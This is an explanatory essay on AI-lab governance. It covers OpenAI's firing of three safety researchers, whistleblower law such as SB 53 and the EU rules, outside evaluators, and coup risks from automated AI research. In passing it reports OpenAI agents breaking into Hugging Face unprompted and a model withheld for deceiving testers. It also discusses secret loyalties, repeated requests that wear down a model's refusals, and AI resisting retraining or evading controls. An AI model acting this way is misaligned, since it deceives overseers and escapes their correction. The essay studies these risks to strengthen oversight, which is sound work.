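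OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with METR.

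The three say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. The company told Wang it was firing her because she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

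On 8 October the dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked the company to keep its promise of outside safety auditors, make sure people could still monitor its most advanced models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

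### What the evidence supports

Some of the public evidence favours the researchers. OpenAI has not shown that any of them passed on a secret. It told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves it unclear what she did wrong.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal.

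Other evidence favours OpenAI. Pachocki and others had also warned about models that nobody can monitor, and they kept their jobs, so that opinion alone was evidently not enough to get someone fired. Employers often have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, as Zvi accepts. The researchers also have an interest in how people see their departure. OpenAI may also have found a real breach of its rules and punished it more harshly because the people responsible had been inconvenient.

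Little has come out since then to settle the matter. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. Twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. So far it has not, and in November it named METR as one of its four outside assessors.

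Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. Employees who don't know which rule the three researchers broke can't be sure they are following it.

### David Robinson's argument about culture

Two days after the firings, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 advanced model releases over three and a half years, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging whether a model is too risky to release.

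OpenAI tends to release a system, find its faults and then strengthen the safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He blamed the confidence of people who had succeeded by moving fast. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that the company's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also wanted new science that could show, before anyone builds a more capable model, whether it will behave safely when nobody is watching.

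Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that Robinson thought people should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws". His view deserves some weight because he had helped to write the rules. A company can follow its testing procedure to the letter and still rush the tests or explain away a bad result. But nuclear plants and airlines needed more than culture to become careful. Regulators license them and can shut them down, and American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA usually get some protection from penalties. Robinson seems to accept part of this, because he said stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

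OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had held one back less than a week earlier, on 28 September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model reportedly did poorly on alignment and deceived people more. That decision suggests safety staff could still affect a release, at least when their results were bad enough, though it doesn't answer Robinson's point that the company relies on catching problems late.

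### From exit agreements to whistleblower laws

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, with nearly $2 million at stake. He wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little protection.

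In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking up, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The letter was not binding, and Sofia Liguori's contract at DeepMind still had a lifelong ban on criticism.

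California addressed part of the complaint in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and adds duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Act protects all employees who report breaches of the law, including SB 53 itself, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of the law.

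The European Union has had a whistleblower directive since 2019. The EU's AI Act extends that directive to cover breaches of the Act from August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025. In the United States, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create the first federal protection written for people who work on AI, but Congress has not passed it.

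| Law | Status | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees, but not contractors | Suspected breaches of law, now including SB 53 | Government agencies, public inquiries, managers, or colleagues able to investigate | Damages and court orders; state fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk | In force | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if lawful | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues able to investigate | Much the same; the burden of proof can shift to the employer |
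| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Workers, contractors and some others, including relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Set by national law; the employer must justify any dismissal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Current and former employees and independent contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, or colleagues able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

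The EU's rules are broad, but the leading American labs employ most of their staff outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco could probably send the AI Office a tip, but she would find it much harder to use a European law to get her job back from a Californian employer.

### A safety researcher and a cluster engineer under SB 53

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, and that her managers intend to release it anyway. Assessing this kind of danger is her job, so SB 53 covers her. She can report it to the attorney general if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial. If the company fires her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. That rule would matter a lot in a dispute like the one at OpenAI,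 where the employer may have had more than one motive.

A cluster engineer who learns that the company is continuing a training run its own safety staff consider dangerous may not be a covered employee under section 1107 of the Labor Code. The section, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". On an ordinary reading, that doesn't include keeping the chips working. LawAI points out that a broader reading is possible, because unauthorised access to model weights can count as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. An engineer who controls access to the weights could therefore argue that she is covered. One who schedules jobs and replaces failed machines would have a much weaker case, and a court may have to decide which engineers qualify.

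If the definition leaves the engineer out, she can still report a breach of the law. SB 53 widens what she can report by turning some of a company's promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The engineer can report a run that breaks the framework, just as the researcher can, but she probably has no protection for reporting one that is dangerous yet lawful. She could tell a safety colleague, who could then report it, but the law would not clearly protect the engineer for that conversation.

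This is a serious gap, because engineers may see things that safety staff don't. A company hiding a run from its safety researchers would still need an engineer to operate the cluster. That engineer may know about the run but not have seen the tests that show why it is dangerous. She would have to work out, perhaps alone, whether it breaks a framework she has never had to apply.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, even for the researcher. It covers only the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a chief executive ordered a model to attack a rival's computers, a person would be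 directing it, so the attack would not count however much damage it did. Employees could still report it as an ordinary crime. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not have covered a warning about the kind of lawful surveillance that Anthropic refused to support.

Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have been a critical safety incident under the Act, since nobody appears to have died or been hurt. The best argument that it was would rest on a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, which applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An employee who had warned about the agents in June would have had to predict harm on a scale that did not occur.

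The Act does better at getting information to a company's directors. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief the board every quarter. Reports to the state may achieve less. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear power to make companies change anything. The $10,000 fine is at most 0.002% of a large developer's revenue, so a company has more to fear from a lawsuit by the employee.

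The attorney general can act under older laws, though. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. The attorney general also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Staff who know more could tell his office, and California's general law would protect them if they had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation.

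### Whether the law protects refusal

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who pass on information, but engineers who want to restrain a lab may need protection for refusing to do the work. California's general whistleblower law forbids employers to retaliate against employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law. A California appeals court held in 2019 that the activity must actually be unlawful, so employees who refuse because they honestly but mistakenly believe it is illegal are not protected.

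SB 53 may have widened this protection by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. An engineer who refused to work on a run that violated the framework could argue that she was refusing to break state law. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court, and a company could weaken it by amending the framework first, provided it published a justification.

The federal bill protects people who give information or assist investigations, but it has no clause on refusing work. Labour law protects some refusals by workers acting together, but an engineer who alone declines a dangerous but lawful task has very little protection in the United States.

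### What Congress might add or remove

The federal bill would help the cluster engineer more than SB 53 does. It covers everyone who works for the company, whatever their job, and includes independent contractors, whom labs often use to test models for danger. The reported danger to public safety, public health or national security must be "substantial and specific", but the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. An employee could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal court if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. Companies could not make her give up these rights in a contract or take the dispute to private arbitration first.

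According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would not pay whistleblowers a reward, which the Securities and Exchange Commission can do in cases of securities fraud. Reinstatement and double back pay would be worth a lot to most workers. But the bill doesn't mention unvested shares, so for a researcher with millions of dollars in them, much would depend on whether a court included them in her damages.

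Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have endorsed it in a letter to the committee responsible. Chuck Grassley, its main sponsor, also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November, and if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised investigations of AI companies, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is unclear what form their work on AI will take.

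Congress could also take protection away. Grassley's bill has no clause that overrides state law, so SB 53 would remain in force beside it. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive such a measure because it covers every industry, but SB 53's duties on AI developers would be much more vulnerable. If Congress suspended those duties, a cluster engineer could no longer report a broken safety framework as a breach of state law, even if the ban on retaliation stayed in force. A federal law that displaced SB 53 would need its own safety duties, or a rule that lets any employee report a serious danger, to keep her as well protected as she is now.

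### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's terms with METR, announced in October, give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its hardware, offices and internal tools. Anthropic's employees should share information with them, except in categories that Anthropic thinks are especially likely to leak, including "model architectures". OpenAI first ran a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

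Outside evaluators can make insiders' knowledge more useful because they do not depend on the lab's managers for promotion, can compare what different teams tell them, and can learn of a problem from a single employee. Suppose ten employees know about a problem and each independently has a 20% chance of telling an evaluator. The evaluator then has about an 89% chance of hearing about it. Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on." If fear of dismissal cut each employee's chance of speaking to 5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the problem would fall to about 40%.

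Anthropic's exception for architectures could be a problem, because the dispute at OpenAI was partly about whether a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning. METR could still compare what a model writes on its scratchpad with what it does, and might notice that the two had stopped matching. But the mismatch would be harder to explain without knowing how the design had changed, and METR might not discover it until the company had already trained the model. The companies have a legitimate reason to protect their designs, which are valuable to competitors and hostile states, but perhaps a small group of evaluators could see them under the same security rules as employees.

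Neither company has given evaluators a veto over releases, as far as the published terms show, and both could presumably end the arrangements. SB 53 gives evaluators no protection from retaliation. The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person doing the work, so it would probably not cover a METR researcher whom the lab does not pay. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to. If OpenAI did fire Korbak for talking to METR, those conversations would therefore probably not have counted as protected disclosures, even though the company had assigned him to have them.

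Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly met this request by telling employees to share information unless it falls into an excluded category. A lab could add a written promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules, and legislators could make that promise enforceable by treating a report to an approved evaluator like a report to a regulator.

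## When AI systems can do the operators' work

Laws and unions can protect employees who refuse a task, but they cannot ensure that the employer needs those employees to get it done. AI companies are automating more and more of their own research and engineering. If they succeed, a leader whose engineers refuse an order could give it to AI systems instead.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the political danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. They point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their instructions, and workers to keep the economy going. Anyone who wants to seize power therefore needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's jobs and obeyed one person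 would remove that need. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, well beyond anything that existed in April 2025.

### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, announced that they had taken power. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Formally, they commanded almost all of the country's armed forces. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building with thousands of supporters outside.

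The plotters prepared to storm the building, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, were unwilling to attack it. Some army commanders stalled, and a few tank crews moved to defend Yeltsin. The assault did not take place, and on 21 August the defence minister withdrew the troops and the coup collapsed.

The officers' reluctance was only one reason the coup failed. The plotters had also failed to arrest Yeltsin and seemed unwilling to take responsibility for a massacre. After the coup, officers had an obvious interest in saying how firmly they had refused. But the plotters did have to worry about whether anyone would obey them, and they had little time to find another unit that could do the job. With an army of obedient machines, they would have had neither problem.

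Refusals like these are unreliable. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces didn't intervene. The plotters in such a coup need help from only a small group of willing soldiers, like a chief executive who needs only three of fifty engineers.

### Loyalty and access inside an AI company

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier, all of which could begin inside an AI developer. One is "singular loyalty", in which a workforce of AI systems openly obeys one leader. In one example, a company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would reduce productivity. Nobody here needs to be planning a crime. With such a system in 2018,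 Google could have built the air gap without the nine engineers who declined to work on it, and Urs Hölzle might never have heard their objections.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve a company or government while working for one person. In 2025, Forethought believed it would be very difficult to give a prominent model such a loyalty without anyone noticing, because doing so would take a lot of technical work. The engineers who would have to do that work, or might come across it, are therefore a safeguard. If AI systems took over the work, a leader could have a secret loyalty built into one model and passed on to its successors, and there might be few people left to notice.

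The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable systems for themselves. Many researchers currently need strong models to do their jobs, but executives could withdraw access to them once AI did the research. Employees would then lose information as well as work, so they couldn't warn anyone about a model they had never used or even heard of.

These dangers are greatest if one developer is far ahead. When several companies have similar models, each can examine the others' systems, and a government can buy from more than one of them. Forethought still sees a serious risk in that situation, but its most alarming examples mostly involve a project with a long lead. Misuse within a single company would require much less power than a coup, since a chief executive could use an AI workforce to deceive his own board without any military support.

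### A chief executive who does not have to ask

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, presents the argument as a story in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will take control of AI away from him. He considers making the company's models secretly loyal to himself, but he lacks the technical skill and is uncomfortable asking his engineers to help with something close to treason. By this time AI systems do most of the company's research, so he assigns the work to them.

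Later models inherit the loyalty, and the government and the armed forces adopt them. Over several years he becomes the real power behind elected presidents.

Insiders have little leverage over the chief executive in the story, mainly because he does not have to ask his engineers for help. A chief executive in 2026 would probably have to ask several, and any of them might refuse or report him. The one in the story still needs a few compliant employees, but he gives them a false reason for what he wants. They might be willing to refuse an illegitimate order, but they don't recognise this one as illegitimate.

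The story assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, that outsiders find it hard to check those goals, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its leader wants power badly enough to take it. The AI Futures Project says the first two assumptions are in some tension, and that safety researchers at leading companies tend to doubt the first. Its members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI systems do not take over themselves. These are personal guesses, and the wide range reflects how uncertain they are.

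A plotter would have to trust an AI system without being able to check its goals, because a system that serves him would look almost the same as one that is exploiting him until it can turn on him. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but the main worry is probably people who are less cautious.

### What automation does to the chance of a block

In the staffing model, automation reduces *k*, the number of people a job needs out of the *n* who can do it. The table shows the chance that refusals block the job if ten people can do it and they decide independently.

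| People the job still needs (*k*) | Chance of a block if each refuses 90% of the time | Chance of a block if each refuses 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 93% | about 5% |
| 2 | about 74% | about 1% |
| 1 | about 35% | about 0.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If the job needs only one person, all ten must refuse to block it, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. If it needs no one, staff cannot block it. The engineers are equally principled in every row of the table.

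Automation can also raise or lower *n*. AI tools may let people with less skill do a specialist's job. If 50 people could then do work that needs only one, and each would refuse 90% of the time, they would all refuse only about 0.5% of the time. But a company might instead dismiss all but two of its operators. If either could do the work alone, then at the same refusal rate they would block it 81% of the time. The last few operators could therefore have more leverage than the larger team had, at least until AI systems took over their work as well. However, the company would choose who stayed, and a leader planning something illegitimate would not keep the two most likely to refuse.

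### How far automation had gone by November 2026

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale from the research institute Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work was at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at that level or the one below, where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. None of it was fully autonomous.

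Anthropic used Claude to produce these figures. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that one agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 activities, another investigated how people had done the work, and a third rated the AI's contribution. Claude may have misjudged its own share. The method would also miss work that nobody wrote about, which may include the unrecorded repairs that make a cluster engineer hard to replace.

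OpenAI instead estimates how often its agents finish a task without human help. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that, in September, the company said someone still had to intervene more than half the time on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, put the success rate on those tasks at 35% in October, up from 13% in March. The rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% over the same period.

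The update also covers operations, which matter more than research to a company's ability to run its existing models. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Work at OpenAI | Estimated share that agents completed alone |
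|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

A 79% success rate is much less useful to a leader who wants to do without engineers than to one who has engineers to deal with the failures. If a job had ten steps and agents succeeded at each 79% of the time, they would complete the job about 9% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because agents might catch and correct some of their own mistakes. But OpenAI's agents evidently could not yet replace its operators, and their weakest result was on code for running models, which any deployment depends on. However, a leader who only wanted to use an existing model might need little new code.

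OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which makes the trend in the figures less certain. Other evidence supports the trend. Researchers ask colleagues for help with faults less often on an internal help channel, and one team has reportedly closed its support sessions. OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, though survey answers may not match what people would actually choose.

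### Independent evidence on the human role

METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited in, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration, but people still controlled the research, and much of the gain came from their using AI as an assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon."

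The estimate is uncertain. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

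Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

An experiment by researchers at Princeton University and their partners supports that conclusion. They gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors unambiguously rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew they were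 judging AI-written work, and companies have since released stronger models.

These findings are compatible because a good assistant can double a team's speed without being able to run the project. OpenAI's researchers likewise said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its recent models, though one pretraining specialist doubted that the human advantage in choosing ideas would last.

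The need for human judgement mostly protects employees' leverage over the next model, because developing it requires researchers who can choose promising ideas. Misusing the current model takes little scientific judgement, so an engineer's power to stop it depends more on whether AI agents can handle routine operations. That power is already weaker than the leverage over the next model, and it may disappear first.

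The most important figure here is the smallest number of people who could keep a company's models running or train a new one, and no company has published it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how companies divide research spending between people and capital, and whether oversight is keeping up with the research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, warns that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A lab could test its dependence on staff fairly simply, for instance by having a small team run a service for a week while everyone else stood by. The result would interest a worried board, but also a chief executive who wanted to know which staff the company could do without.

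### Training models to refuse

If staff can no longer block an illegitimate order, the AI systems that replace them might be able to refuse it. Forethought recommends that developers write such refusals into a model's specification, the document that describes how the model should behave. Models would refuse to break the law, and those used for AI research would also refuse to help anyone get around the company's security or give a future model a secret loyalty.

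In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic notes that people who seize power illegitimately have traditionally needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such power grabs, even if Anthropic makes the request. It also asks Claude to object openly rather than deceive its developers, sabotage their work or resist retraining.

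A model that can refuse could help a lot while a job still needs people. If a job needs any one of ten engineers, and each refuses 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten refuse and block it. If the job also needs a model that refuses half the time, the chance of a block rises to about 67%, assuming the engineers and the model decide independently. Once the job needs no engineers, the chance falls to 50%, because only the model can block it.

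Unlike a thousand employees, however, a thousand copies of one model have the same training, so a justification that persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest. A person can also repeat a refused request to a new copy that has no memory of the last attempt. If a model refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses 100 times in a row is only about 37%. An engineer whose boss asked her a hundred times to break the law would remember and would probably tell somebody. To get the same effect from a model, developers would need to monitor for repeated requests.

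The model must also recognise what it is being asked to do. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately give a model a hidden goal to test whether auditors can find it, and this work looks much like an attempt to create a real secret loyalty. Forethought suggests allowing such work but logging it and checking it against the person's official duties, or requiring several people to approve it. Without that context, a model given one small task may have as little information about the whole project as an engineer whose work is compartmentalised.

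Some models may not have these rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company has said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Developers also keep versions with few safeguards for testing. Forethought would require people to use these versions only through systems that record their use, or only with several people's permission, and it raises the possibility of not training them at all.

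### Who trains the model

The most serious objection is that the leader a model is supposed to restrain may also control its training. A company can rewrite a model's constitution more easily than it can change the consciences of a thousand employees, and post-training costs little. If the same executives can change a model's rules, those rules are no more secure than Google's pledge on weapons was. If the rules are published, though, staff and customers can at least notice when the wording changes.

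Even an honest writer of such rules would have a lot of power, because laws conflict and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about who is entitled to give orders. Forethought considers training models to follow what the writer intended, but rejects this because the writer might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text. A committee could interpret the rules instead, but if every AI system deferred to it, its members could seize power themselves. Models could interpret the text themselves, which would avoid that problem, but they might act on a loophole that no sensible person would accept. Forethought's most confident advice is to test the rules on as many strange and controversial cases as possible before relying on them.

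A government may also object to a model that refuses. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic treated Claude's trained refusals as manipulation, which gives a company with defence customers a reason to train its models to refuse less often.

### Whether a refusing AI is itself a danger

A model that declines orders it considers illegitimate might misjudge them. An engineer who wrongly refuses to make an urgent security fix delays it only until her manager finds a colleague to make it, but if every copy of a model makes the same mistake, no one else may be available. People could also exploit the model's suspicion by persuading it that a lawful government or a properly appointed board had no authority. An AI system could also disobey to pursue its own aims and claim to be acting on conscience. Developers have reason to worry about this, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company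 in July without anyone ordering them to.

The usual answer is that the model may refuse to act but may not interfere. It could decline to write a piece of code, but it could not delete the project or stop its developers from shutting it down. This makes its mistakes much less dangerous, because people can do the work themselves or use another system. That remedy works only while some people still know how to do the work, so a company that relies on models that can refuse has a reason to keep some engineers in practice.

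If a model resists retraining, its developers cannot correct it when its judgement is bad, but if it accepts retraining, a leader can have its objections removed. Anthropic's constitution favours accepting correction, which seems right while nobody can verify an AI system's goals. But the model's refusal then protects the public only as long as no single person can order the retraining. Retraining would therefore need the approval of several people whom the leader did not appoint, under something like the two-person control that companies already apply to model weights.

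### Records and access for several parties

People can hold a leader to such rules only if they can see what he is doing. Forethought wants developers to tell employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors what their models can do, who is using them, for what, and with how much compute. It also wants AI systems to alert outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup.

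About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, Mint reports. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and sent about 50 of them to people. Whoever chooses those 50 therefore has a good deal of power, and an alert about the chief executive would have to reach somebody he could not dismiss.

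The outside evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI are giving access could be among the people who receive the records. METR's study shows that a company can let outsiders see evidence while keeping much of it from the public. That may be enough to catch misuse. But records only help once somebody has read them, and if AI systems can carry out an order in an afternoon, the damage could be done before a weekly review.

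Sharing access to the models would make it harder for a leader to get far ahead of everyone who might check him. Forethought proposes that employees on several teams and outside auditors use the same AI research systems as the executives, and that no small group get much more compute. It would restrict hacking tools at first to people defending critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee military tools. Sharing access widely conflicts with the advice of security specialists, who want fewer people to have access so that fewer can steal or misuse a model. For the most dangerous capabilities, it seems a reasonable compromise to let a few dozen people on different teams use a system under monitoring, without being able to copy it. Outsiders would still depend on the company to choose those people.

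Forethought also recommends that employees keep some influence over AI development after AI can replace them, with different human teams in charge of different stages. In the staffing model, this means fixing *k* by rule when the work no longer requires anyone. Such a rule would slow a company down relative to a competitor that dropped it. By June 2026, human code review was already the constraint on how fast Anthropic could use what Claude wrote, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers in a hurry might also approve almost anything, so a company could meet the rule without getting much protection from it.

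A determined leader might abolish all these safeguards. Forethought replies that he could not change some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract with a government, and that removing others would be hard to justify if they imposed little burden. It also expects that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, so safeguards could prevent attempts even if a determined leader could remove them. That is plausible, but the safeguards would have to be in place before the opportunity arises.

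Employees who want a rule that keeps people in charge of retraining may not have much time to get one. Vlădescu reports that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had expected AI systems to be able to build their successors by the end of 2028, and has since said that 2027 is more likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Clark's forecast could easily be wrong by years, but employees would do better to ask for the rule while their company still needs them to train its models.
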